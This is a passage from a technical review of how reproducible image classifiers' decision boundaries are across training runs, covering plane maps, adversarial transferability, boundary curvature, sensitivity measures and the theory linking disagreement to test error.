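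How much this guarantees depends on $L$. With $L = 5$ and $n = 3{,}072$, at least 99.4% of random-pixel images have a score within 0.1 of the median. But ordinary image networks are much less smooth. Paiton and colleagues report that worst-case changes of length 0.25 reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 2%. If such a network starts out nearly certain of its label, its score must fall by about half over a distance of 0.25, which requires $L$ to be above 100. At that value, the formula gives a negative probability for $t = 0.1$, so it guarantees nothing. The plots of shuffled and random images therefore provide better evidence than the theorem does that regions far from photographs are uniform.

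Mixup, a training method in which the network learns from blends of two images, is also a precedent for using planes between photographs. Somepalli and colleagues took from that work the idea that boundaries have structure between data points as well as close to them.

### Optimizers, architectures and width

The table gives the reproducibility score for four architectures and three ways of training them, with test accuracy in brackets. ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer divide the image into patches and learn how to combine information from them.

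| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% (93.0%) | 83.7% (95.3%) | 87.2% (95.7%) |
| VGG | 81.2% (92.9%) | 80.9% (93.1%) | 84.2% (93.9%) |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% (82.2%) | 66.5% (82.0%) | 68.1% (82.2%) |
| ViT | 69.6% (70.9%) | 75.1% (75.5%) | 75.2% (74.7%) |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimizer, moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the current batch. Adam also adjusts the step size for each weight. Somepalli and colleagues conclude from the table that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam. That holds for ResNet-18 and the ViT, but for VGG and MLP-Mixer Adam scores higher by 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. The ViT's accuracy also rose by nearly five points when they switched from Adam to SGD, so part of its gain in reproducibility may come from better training in general.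 The table doesn't report the spread of the scores, and the smallest differences may be noise.

Sharpness-aware minimization has a more consistent effect. Before each step, it looks for the small change in weights that most increases the error, then updates the network to reduce the error at that point. This favours weights that still perform well after small changes. The method raised the score by more than three points for both convolutional networks and by 1.6 for MLP-Mixer, but by less than 0.1 for the ViT. The ViT's accuracy fell slightly even as its score rose, so a more reproducible boundary is not necessarily more accurate.

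Accuracy doesn't determine the score across architectures either. MLP-Mixer is more accurate than the ViT, yet its runs agree less.

Somepalli and colleagues also compared networks from different families. The convolutional networks all had similar regions, with or without shortcut connections between layers. The ViT, MLP-Mixer and a simple fully connected network differed from them and from each other. For example, on one plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the ViT and MLP-Mixer each had an "automobile" region in all three runs, while the convolutional networks had none. This is good evidence that a recipe leaves a recognizable pattern in the boundary, because the same unexpected region is unlikely to appear three times by chance.

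The paper's stronger conclusion is that ResNet-18 and the ViT make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. The accuracies in the table contradict the claim about similar predictions, because a network that is right on 95.3% of test images and one that is right on 75.5% must label at least 19.8% of them differently. The paper used a small six-layer ViT because it trains quickly. Some of the difference between the families therefore comes from how well the networks had learned the task, and a fair comparison would need architectures with about the same accuracy.

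Wider networks, which have more filters in each layer, had more reproducible regions. The widest, a WideResNet with 30 times the usual number of filters, scored 86.6%, against 83.7% for ResNet-18 with the same optimizer. Two training runs of this network still differ on more than 13% of plane points, although the paper describes wide architectures as "producing nearly identical models across training runs". With sharpness-aware minimization, the much smaller ResNet-18 scored slightly above 86.6%.

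Distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher", can also bring two boundaries closer together. Somepalli and colleagues compared each teacher with its student and with a network that had the student's architecture and initial weights but ordinary training. In almost every combination, the student's boundary was closer to the teacher's. The teacher's outputs on training images must therefore carry some information about where its boundary lies between those images. Ordinary labels carry less because they give only the correct class, not how close the teacher came to choosing another.

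### Fragmented regions at the interpolation threshold

Width doesn't always make boundaries more reproducible. As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) demonstrated it for several types of model, including neural networks. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training labels.

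Somepalli and colleagues examined the decision boundary around this peak using ResNet-18 networks of different widths $k$, where the standard network has $k = 64$. They gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, the same labels in every run, and trained each network for 4,000 epochs. Test error reached a low point at $k = 4$, rose to a peak at $k = 10$, and fell steadily at larger widths.

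The maps changed along with the error. On one plane, the network with $k = 4$ fitted only one of the three corner images and had low confidence everywhere. At $k = 10$ it fitted all three, but the plane was split into many small regions. By $k = 20$ most of these had merged, and at $k = 64$ the borders were smooth.

To check this on more planes, they defined a fragmentation score, the average number of connected regions on a plane, and computed it over 1,000 triplets. In the earlier airplane, frog and bird example, the first network has three regions and the second has four, if each class forms one connected region. With label noise, the fragmentation score peaked sharply around $k = 10$.

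The reproducibility score dropped at the same width, so the small regions mostly differed between runs. It dropped in the same way when Somepalli and colleagues kept the initial weights fixed and varied the order of the data. Very narrow networks had high reproducibility scores, even though they made many errors. Without label noise, test error had no second peak, but fragmentation still rose slightly near $k = 7$ and reproducibility fell slightly.

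Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the fragmentation comes from an unstable fit and not from the wrong labels themselves. A network that fits the label "truck" to an image of a car must have a truck region around that image, but wider networks fit almost all the wrong labels with far fewer regions. They also measured the average distance from training images to the boundary in random directions. Beyond $k = 10$ this distance grew, even for the mislabelled images, so the regions around those images were getting larger while test error was falling.

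The threshold is less exact than this account suggests. According to the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, networks with $k = 10$ fitted most of the correctly labelled images but still missed some of the mislabelled ones, and training error reached zero only at much larger widths. Test error peaked at a smaller width than the networks needed to fit the training data perfectly, whereas in simple models the two points coincide.

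An independent experiment supports the finding that decision regions multiply at the threshold. In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) trained small convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, using three seeds per width and 10% wrong labels. They measured fragmentation by counting regions on 500 planes, each through three images of the same class, and found that it followed the test error through its peak and second descent. They did not compare regions across runs, so they did not test whether regions differ by seed.

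Mouton and colleagues then asked whether fragmentation predicts how well other networks perform on new data. They used a public collection of trained networks, divided into tasks, and ranked the networks by the gap between their training and test accuracy. On the four tasks reserved for testing, the number of regions had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with this gap. The share of the plane assigned to classes other than those of the three corner images had a higher correlation, 0.66. The size of the unexpected regions seems to matter more than their number. This is plausible because a region covering a single grid point adds as much to the fragmentation score as one covering a quarter of the plane.

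Most large networks are probably not near this threshold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggests that common practices such as stopping training early may be the reason. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) does show the effect in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model. One of the best-known early examples, on handwritten digits, may partly be an artefact. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) found that the second descent there begins exactly where the earlier experiment changed how it set the initial weights, but it also found double descent when all the networks were initialised the same way. Networks that only just fit noisy labels are a poor source of boundary points,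 because much of their boundary will not be there in the next run.

### How similar is 87%?

Even with the best training method in the table, two ResNet-18 networks give different labels to 12.8% of plane points. Whether that counts as strong similarity depends on what it is compared with. For networks trained with SGD, the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares agreement on plane points with agreement on test images, both unaltered and altered by rotation, blurring, cropping and similar changes.

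| Network | Test images | Altered test images | Plane points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| ViT | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Two ResNet-18 networks disagree on about 4% of test images but on 16% of plane points. Rotating and blurring ordinary photographs reduces agreement by almost the same amount as blending images. The four recipes rank in the same order in every column, so the much simpler comparison on test images would have been enough to rank them by reproducibility, although the planes also show where two networks differ.

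The score also averages over both points deep inside a region and points near its border. Two networks that have learned the task will almost always agree deep inside a region. The corners of each plane are training images, which most of these networks classify correctly, so agreement around them is weak evidence of a shared boundary. Agreement near the border can be much lower without changing the average much.

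Suppose one network's border between cat on the left and dog on the right runs down the middle of a 50-by-50 grid, and a second network's border lies three columns further right. The networks label those three columns, or 150 points, differently, so they agree on 94% of the grid. In the four columns closest to the first network's border, two on each side, they agree on the two cat columns and disagree on the two dog columns. Agreement there is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Someone planning to use points from that strip as reference points would see the problem only in the second figure.

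We can roughly estimate the size of such shifts. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are about 20 units apart, and a plane with its margins is about 24 units wide. If a single straight border crossed the plane, a disagreement of 12.8% would mean that it moved by about 3 units on average. Planes with several regions have longer borders, so the typical shift would be smaller, but still large compared with the 0.25 units within which Paiton and colleagues could change almost every label.

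By the same estimate, neighbouring grid points are about half a unit apart, so the maps can miss a feature 0.25 units across. The directions in which the boundary is closest to a photograph are also very unlikely to lie in a plane through two other photographs. Paiton and colleagues found that boundary points between two test images lie on less curved parts of the boundary than the boundary points closest to an image. The maps therefore show the broad division of the space between photographs. Two networks could agree on that division but differ in the fine structure around each image, or the other way round.

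Disagreement on a plane is also not an error in the usual sense. A point halfway between a frog and an airplane looks like a double exposure and has no correct label. Ordinary training never includes such an image, so the data doesn't directly determine how a network should label it. Many grid points also lie outside the triangle between the photographs, which covers only about 35% of the grid's area when it spans the full width. At those points, at least one photograph has a negative weight, so the image is not a blend and may have pixel values that no photograph could have.

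Blends can still help find a boundary. *MedISure* (2023) blended brain scans that showed a tumour with scans that did not, to find where a classifier's prediction changed. It notes that blended images may differ from true test images, but found that the classifier's mistakes generally lay around the boundary they revealed.

Somepalli and colleagues compared networks trained with and without mixup, which blends training images, and judged the difference in their maps to be slight. For ResNet-18, the score between the two versions was 77.4%, about six points below the score between two ordinary runs. For the ViT it was 80.8%, above the 75.1% between two ordinary runs. It would be strange if adding mixup changed a network less than changing the seed. Perhaps the two versions started from the same initial weights, or mixup makes the ViT's regions more regular, but the supplement doesn't settle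 this.

A score limited to the boundary region would be more useful. One could mark every grid point within a fixed distance of the first network's border, then record how often the second network also has a border within that distance and how often that border separates the same two classes. The reproducibility score cannot separate these two measurements. If the score used label agreement inside a narrow strip, it would also have to measure how far the border moved, because in the cat and dog example the strip's agreement stays at 50% whether the border moves by three columns or ten.

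No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the reproducibility score on larger or pretrained networks. In the original work, the only pretrained network served as a teacher for distillation. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with much more in common than networks trained from scratch, so their boundaries may be closer together. But the 87.2% comes from small networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random initial weights, and it can't be applied to fine-tuned networks without a new measurement.

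## Distances and directions between two networks' boundaries

To compare how far two networks' boundaries are from a test image, one starts at the image, moves in a fixed direction until the first network's label changes, then repeats this with the second network and compares the two lengths. Maps on planes also show where the networks assign different labels, but the score computed from them is a share of points rather than a distance.

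Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this method in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* to study a security problem. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model mislabels it. Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning they also fool models that weren't used to make them. Boundaries that lie close together would explain this, since a step that crosses one would usually cross the other.

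### Measuring along a line

Let $f(x)$ be the label that a model gives to the image $x$, and let $d$ be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The minimum distance is the length of the shortest step in that direction that changes the label:

$$\text{MinDist}_d(f,x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x+\epsilon d) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The inter-boundary distance is the gap between two models' label changes on the same line:

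$$\text{InterDist}_d(f_1,f_2,x) = |\text{MinDist}_d(f_1,x) - \text{MinDist}_d(f_2,x)|.$$

Tramèr and colleagues used three directions:

- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test image of a different class.
- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made for the first model.
- The random direction points to a random place in the input space where the first model gives a different label.

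They moved along each line in steps of 0.05 and averaged the results over the test set. Their main dataset was MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They compared a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between classes) and a fully connected neural network.

For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. The same was true on a dataset of Android malware. The main exception was the adversarial direction for the support vector machine, where the gaps were much larger. For two neural networks, the average distance to the first network's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had gone through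 adversarial training. In the legitimate direction, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary.

If the second network changes its label 0.32 further along the line than the first, the first network's boundary point has a margin of at most 0.32 under the second network. That is about a fifth of the distance from an ordinary image to the first network's boundary, so the point is near both boundaries by the relative standard.

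The comparison provides weaker evidence about repeated runs of one training setup, because most of the pairs combine different types of model. The pair of neural networks is closest to that case. The inter-boundary distance also does not account for which class lies beyond the boundary, so it can be small even where the two boundaries separate different classes.

A small gap between the boundaries can also mean that a point on the first is not on the second. Suppose an image is 1.64 from the first network's boundary and 1.96 from the second's. A step of 1.7 fools only the first network, while a step of 2 fools both. Tramèr and colleagues made their adversarial examples with steps of length 5, which overshoot the first boundary by 3.36 on average, about ten times the average gap. Examples made this way can transfer reliably even when the boundaries don't coincide.

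### Counting shared directions

Tramèr and colleagues also counted the perpendicular directions in which a step of fixed length fools a model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training error at an image, which is the direction in which that error rises fastest. For a short step $r$, the error rises by about $g \cdot r$. If a rise of $\gamma$ is enough to change the label, the largest possible number of perpendicular steps of length $\epsilon$ that each achieve it is

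$$k = \left\lfloor \left(\frac{\epsilon \|g\|}{\gamma}\right)^2 \right\rfloor,$$

up to the number of input dimensions. The limit holds because the squared cosines between $g$ and a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1. If a step along the gradient would raise the error by five times the required amount, there are 25 such directions. Each has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, so it points about 78 degrees away from it.

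With steps of length 5 on MNIST, an average of 44.28 directions fooled a fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper one. Between two convolutional networks of different designs, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred.

Sharing 25 directions need not mean that two networks share a great deal of structure. If both had the same flat boundary at a distance of 1, steps of length 5 would give 25 shared directions, since $(5/1)^2 = 25$, even though the single direction at right angles to the boundary describes everything they have in common. The count depends on the step length as much as on the boundary. It is still evidence that the second boundary is neither much farther away nor steeply tilted, but this evidence is weak for the convolutional networks.

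Paiton and colleagues object that the directions were not exactly perpendicular. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clipped them to that range after computing the steps, which changes the angles between the steps. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found no exactly perpendicular pairs. Steps that are not quite perpendicular usually still span as many dimensions, but they share a component, which can make it easier for all of them to cross the same boundary, so the counts are best treated as rough.

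### Points just across the boundary

A reference point has to lie close to the boundary, so the relevant test is whether adversarial examples near the boundary transfer, rather than whether large steps do. Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested this in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST and searched along its decision boundary to find 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 test images. They then trained 100 more networks that differed from the first only in their initial weights, and recorded how many of these networks each example fooled.

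On average, only 8% of the new networks misclassified a given example, and only 2% gave it the same wrong label as the original network. On CIFAR-10, with a 19-layer VGG network and 100 images, the averages were 36% and 23%. So even when an example crossed a new network's boundary, it often landed in a different wrong class than it had in the original network.

If the boundaries of fresh runs were equally likely to lie on either side of the original one, about half of the points just beyond the original boundary would transfer. The rates are probably lower because the search looks for places where the original network's boundary is unusually close to the image, and another network's boundary will rarely be as close in the same direction. The inter-boundary distance hides this effect because it measures the size of the gap but not which boundary is closer to the image.

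A result from Tramèr and colleagues fits this explanation. They searched only within the small region around each image where the original network is exactly linear. This found adversarial examples for 93% of images, but only 17% of those examples transferred, compared with 95% of those found by stepping along the gradient. A search that closely follows the details of one network seems to find points specific to that network.

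Katzir and Elovici explain why transfer varies so much between adversarial examples. An example transfers exactly when it and the original image lie on different sides of the target network's boundary. This almost restates the definition, but it means that the average similarity between two networks can't determine whether a particular example transfers. They attribute the boundary's position to the training data, the training algorithm and luck. They argue that where training examples are sparse, training has little effect on the network's behaviour, and the initial random weights largely determine where the boundary runs. Their experiments show that the outcome depends on the initial weights, but they do not test whether sparse data is the reason.

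They conclude that nobody can predict whether a given example will fool a given network without knowing that network's weights. The average success rate of an example is easier to predict, because it depends mostly on the image it came from. On MNIST, the success rates of the 100 examples from one image had a standard deviation of 0.02 on average, compared with 0.18 across all examples. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.19 and 0.45.

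The standard deviation of 0.45 is odd. Success rates between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.36 can't have a standard deviation above 0.48, so 0.45 would mean that most examples fool either nearly every network or almost none. But Katzir and Elovici also report that perfect transfer was extremely rare. Perhaps they computed the 0.45 from individual successes and failures instead of from each example's success rate. This matters because if transfer were all or nothing, a small batch of runs would be enough to pick out the points that work.

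They also compared examples made with two original networks that differed only in their initial weights. With identical search settings, the outcomes matched in 80% of cases, but mostly because both examples failed. When they left out the examples that fooled no network, the outcomes matched in 27% of cases.

Transfer is an imperfect measure of shared boundaries, because a high transfer rate can also mean that the target model is easy to fool. When Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by letting many decision trees vote, the average success rate was 74%. If this rate measured similarity, a convolutional network's boundary would be closer to a random forest's than to that of another network trained with the same recipe. More likely, random forests are easy to fool with this kind of change.

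### What the data contribute

Part of the shared structure comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the 3s and 7s from MNIST, computed the average image of each class, and moved every test image a distance of 4 from its own average towards the other. This uses no model at all, yet it fooled every model they tried:

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
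| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The correct digit remained obvious to a person. Models that learn this task well therefore tend to have a boundary that crosses the line between the two averages, regardless of their type and presumably their seed. The effect was weakest for the convolutional network, the type of model used for most results on repeated runs.

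The data can also make two models' boundaries differ. Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels in the centre of each digit so that they had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A quadratic model can classify the digits perfectly by multiplying the two values, but a linear model can't use this pattern. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, ordinary adversarial examples still fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of one of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model, but neither attack worked on the other model.

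So two models can both be accurate and fragile without sharing the part of the boundary where they are fragile. This example depends on one model being unable to learn what the other learns. Two training runs of the same recipe can learn the same things, so they could differ in this way only if several patterns in the data predict the label and chance decides which one each run relies on.

### Distances and curvature from seed to seed

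Paiton and colleagues give the most detailed recent description of the boundary around single images. Their search finds perpendicular directions in order of their distance to the boundary, shortest first, and keeps every pixel within its valid range. This avoids the problem they found in the earlier counts.

On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.25 in the closest direction changed the label that an ordinary ResNet-50 gave to almost every image. A step of the same length in the tenth direction changed the label for nearly 90% of images. After adversarial training, 80% of images kept their correct label even when moved 0.25 in the closest direction.

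They also measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which describe how sharply it bends at a point in each of several perpendicular directions. This requires second derivatives, so they trained networks with smooth activation functions. At every point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved in the directions where it lay close to the image than in random directions, and adversarial training made it flatter. Architecture and accuracy mattered much less than the training method.

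To check whether such results depend on the seed, Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks with five seeds, both with and without adversarial training. For a single image, the lengths of successive steps across the boundary varied less between the five seeds than between images under one seed. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained only one network of each kind on CIFAR-10.

If the result holds for images in general, an image close to the boundary in one run will usually be close to it in the next, which would be useful for ranking images by their margin. But the researchers ran a new search for each network, so the steps to the boundary could point in different directions under different seeds. They compared the lengths of these steps but did not test whether a boundary point of one network was also a boundary point of another.

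Two boundaries can have equal distances and curvatures without coinciding. Classifiers B and C from the earlier two-class example both have flat boundaries that are 2.6 from each class mean, so any statistic based on distance or curvature would be the same for both. But the boundaries meet at an angle of 41 degrees, so the shortest path across one runs in a different direction from the shortest path across the other.

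Results on MNIST also may not carry over to CIFAR-10, because most MNIST pixels are pure black or white and many steps soon reach the limit on pixel values. The search found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions for more than 95% of MNIST images but at least 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. A seed check on CIFAR-10 that also compared directions would be much more informative.

Paiton and colleagues recorded which class lay across the boundary from an image in each of the 50 directions they found. They measured the variety of these classes by their entropy, which is zero when every direction leads to the same class. Adversarial training increased the entropy for eight of the ten classes in a ResNet-50, but for only six in a larger WideResNet. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in one architecture and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the other. With one seed per network, it is impossible to say how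 much of this difference is due to chance.

### The size of the boundary

The size of a boundary is another property that can repeat without fixing its position. Burfitt and colleagues, who estimate it from the share of random points close to the boundary, rely on a formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939 for the volume of a thin tube around a surface. If the tube extends a short distance $\epsilon$ on both sides, its volume is approximately

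$$2\epsilon \times \text{size of the boundary}.$$

In experiments that varied the amount of dropout on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries. The relationship was less consistent across datasets for fully connected networks.

Their test for closeness takes a single step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient and checks whether the label changes. This can miss a nearby boundary. In networks trained far beyond their best test performance, the gradient at points away from the boundary was often so small that the computer rounded it to zero, leaving the test no direction to follow. Comparisons between short and long training runs therefore need some care.

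Two boundaries can have the same size but different positions, as with classifiers A and B from the earlier example. Their boundaries have the same size within any ball centred on the midpoint between the class means. But if the second coordinate of points on A's boundary has a standard normal distribution, only 16% of those points lie within 0.1 of B's boundary.

The tube method could easily measure this overlap. Using the same random points, one would divide the number close to both boundaries by the number close to at least one. The result would be 1 for identical boundaries and near 0 for boundaries that have the same size but lie in different places.

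### Comparing scores

In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) compare the scores that networks assign to test images instead of searching for the boundary. They consider two classes and start from the observation that networks with similar accuracy and low pairwise disagreement can still have very different scores. For each test image, they take the difference between the two class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The sign of this difference gives the label, and its size is the score margin.

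They collect these differences over the test set and draw a curve that shows, for each value, what share of images falls at or below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two such curves by their largest vertical gap. In a fuller version from 2024, Banerjee and colleagues give a threshold for this gap, which is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{N}}$$

for a 5% risk of false alarm with $N$ test images per curve. With 4,000 images the threshold is 3 percentage points, and with 400,000 it is 0.3. Given enough data, the test would therefore reject almost any pair of networks, however trivial their difference.

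To avoid this, they ask how much of one network's data they would have to discount before the test no longer detected a difference. This share, the trimming level, measures how far a network is from the average of the other runs. In the 2023 experiments, they trained 100 small convolutional networks on two CIFAR-10 classes for each source of randomness. One network had about the same accuracy and disagreement as another but gave many more images a score close to zero. Accuracy also settled earlier in training than the scores did, and networks kept moving closer to the average after that.

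The 2023 work compares each network with an ensemble, which averages the scores of the other networks image by image. Averaging tends to remove extreme values, so an ensemble's curve may differ from any single network's even if all the runs are alike. The 2024 version also averages the networks' curves, which better represents a typical run.

These tests can reveal differences between two networks that label counts miss, but they can't show that the networks share a boundary. Suppose one network gives image P a score difference of 0.1 and image Q a difference of 5, while another network does the reverse. Their curves are identical, although each network places a different image near its boundary. Even comparing score differences image by image wouldn't give the distances to the boundary, because images with the same score difference can lie at different distances from it.

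Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, score each input by combining an ensemble's score margin with how much each network's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. An input gets a high consistency score if the ensemble clearly prefers one class and small changes barely affect the predictions. They use the score to decide which cases a human expert should review.

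They prove, under assumptions about stability and smoothness, that the scores from a finite ensemble approach those of the whole population of models as the numbers of models and sampled changes grow. They tested the method on language models fine-tuned for text tasks and for classifying tabular data. Compared with a single model, ensembles substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that went unreviewed, but sent moderately more cases to the expert.

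This is the weaker, statistical kind of repeatability. Two large ensembles should agree on which inputs are unstable, so the method could help identify boundary regions that result from a training recipe. The method applies the small changes to the model's embedding of the input (the list of numbers the model uses to represent it), which is a limitation because inputs that are close together in one model need not be close in another.

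### Sensitivity as a guide to the boundary

Some researchers look for boundaries by measuring sensitivity, the largest effect that a tiny change in the input can have on the output. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that sensitivity is only sometimes high near a boundary, even though the label changes there.

They begin with two equally common classes whose inputs have normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If the class means are a distance $D$ apart and $r$ is the signed distance from the boundary, an ideal classifier gives one class the probability

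$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha r}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{D}{\sigma^2}.$$

This probability changes fastest at $r = 0$. In the earlier example, where the means are 6 apart and the variance is 1, its slope is 1.5 at the boundary and about 0.015 one unit away, so a map of sensitivity would show the boundary clearly.

But most classifiers compute a score before a probability. If training uses cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the ideal score in this example is $\alpha r$. Its slope is 6 everywhere, so the sensitivity map would be flat. If training instead minimises the squared difference from targets of +1 and −1, the ideal score is $2p - 1$, which again changes fastest at the boundary. The two networks have the same boundary, but searching for high sensitivity in their scores would find it only in the second.

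With three or more classes, even the probabilities can be misleading. For classes whose means are all equally far apart, sensitivity is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

$$\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities. Take a boundary point where two classes have a probability of 0.35 each and a third has 0.30. The largest eigenvalue is 0.35. A short step towards the first class changes the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.25 and 0.29, and the eigenvalue rises to 0.37. Sensitivity is therefore lower on the boundary than beside it. In this three-class model, the peak turns into a dip when the third class has a probability above about 24% at the boundary.

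These results are for ideal classifiers and simple distributions, and trained networks will follow them only roughly. But the results suggest that the method is least reliable for inputs that could plausibly belong to several classes, which are the inputs someone looking for boundary regions is likely to choose. The direction of greatest sensitivity is more reliable, because in these models it points straight across the boundary even where sensitivity dips. An input with a high reading should therefore count as a boundary point only after a check that the label changes nearby.

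## What theory says about when runs agree

Two classifiers that each mislabel 5% of inputs can disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 10%, if they never err on the same input. In practice, their disagreement tends to be near 5%. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) observed that when two models learn from separate training sets of the same size, their disagreement rate nearly equals their test error. They found this for neural networks, decision trees and kernel support vector machines. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan et al., 2021) showed that disagreement still nearly equals test error when two networks learn from the same data and differ only in the random seed, which is more surprising because shared data should make their predictions more alike.

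In one of their experiments they trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over 100 networks for each source of variation:

| What differed between runs | Test error | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

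Sharing the training images lowered disagreement by only four or five percentage points.

### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Nakkiran and Bansal found that many inputs have more disagreement than error and many others have less, and that the differences cancel out over the whole test set. This contradicts one possible explanation of why disagreement matches error overall, which is that every input is either easy, so that all runs get it right, or so hard that each run picks a label at random. If that were true, disagreement would equal error on every input.

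Jiang and colleagues trace this balance to calibration across runs. Let $v_k(x)$ be the share of a recipe's runs that assign class $k$ to the input $x$. The recipe satisfies class-wise calibration if, for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

$$P(y = k \mid v_k(x) = q) = q,$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Of all the images that 70% of runs call "cat", 70% must really be cats.

Suppose there are only two classes, and for each of 100 images, 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Two new runs disagree on such an image with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. If the recipe is calibrated, 70 of the images are cats, which 30% of runs get wrong, and 30 are dogs, which 70% of runs get wrong. The average error is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, the same as the disagreement rate. The two rates are equal only over the group, because disagreement is 42% on every image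 while error is 30% on each cat and 70% on each dog.

The same calculation works for any share $q$. Both rates equal $2q(1-q)$ within each group of images, so they are also equal over all the data.

With more than two classes, a weaker condition called class-aggregated calibration is enough. It requires that, among all image-class pairs where the class gets a share $q$ of the votes, the class is correct in a share $q$ of the pairs. "Cat" votes can then be overconfident if "frog" votes are underconfident enough to offset them. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the recipe's total calibration error, which adds up the deviations from this condition over all values of $q$.

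Both forms of calibration concern how many runs vote for a class, not how confident a single network is. Earlier research found that single networks tend to be overconfident, while averages over several networks are better calibrated. Jiang and colleagues found that votes were roughly calibrated on CIFAR-10, but they don't prove that training must make them so. The theorem therefore explains one regularity using another that is more informative but still unexplained.

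### When the votes are not calibrated

The two-class calculation also gives the size of the gap when calibration fails. If a share $q$ of runs vote "cat" on a group of images but only a share $a$ of them are cats, then

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (q-a)(2q-1).$$

With $q = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the error is 46% while disagreement stays at 42%. So if the votes are too one-sided, disagreement underestimates error. In the table, disagreement was about 3 percentage points lower than error for networks that shared their training images, while the gap was just over 1 point for networks with separate images. The networks that shared images also had a calibration error of about 0.10, twice that of the others.

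At $q = 0.5$ the gap is zero for every value of $a$. Images that split the runs evenly, which a benchmark designer would pick as lying on the edge between two classes, can therefore be badly calibrated without affecting the equality. A close match between disagreement and error is no evidence that the vote shares on these images are calibrated.

The match between disagreement and error rates can also fail on ordinary test images. In the study of planes by Somepalli and colleagues, two ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD disagreed on 4.0% of test images and had an error rate of 4.7%, about as expected. But two small vision transformers disagreed on only 13.1% and had an error rate of 24.5%. If the two figures come from comparable runs, these transformers shared many more of their mistakes than calibrated runs could.

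Results on unfamiliar data are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 network on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on all four. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement between them roughly matched their error, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

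The theorem does not explain why a single pair of networks is enough, which Jiang and colleagues list among the gaps in their explanation. With two networks, a class can receive only 0, 50 or 100% of the votes, so the pair is poorly calibrated, with a calibration error above 0.42 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Yet the disagreement between two networks was close to the average over all pairs, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

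### The objection that the method is circular

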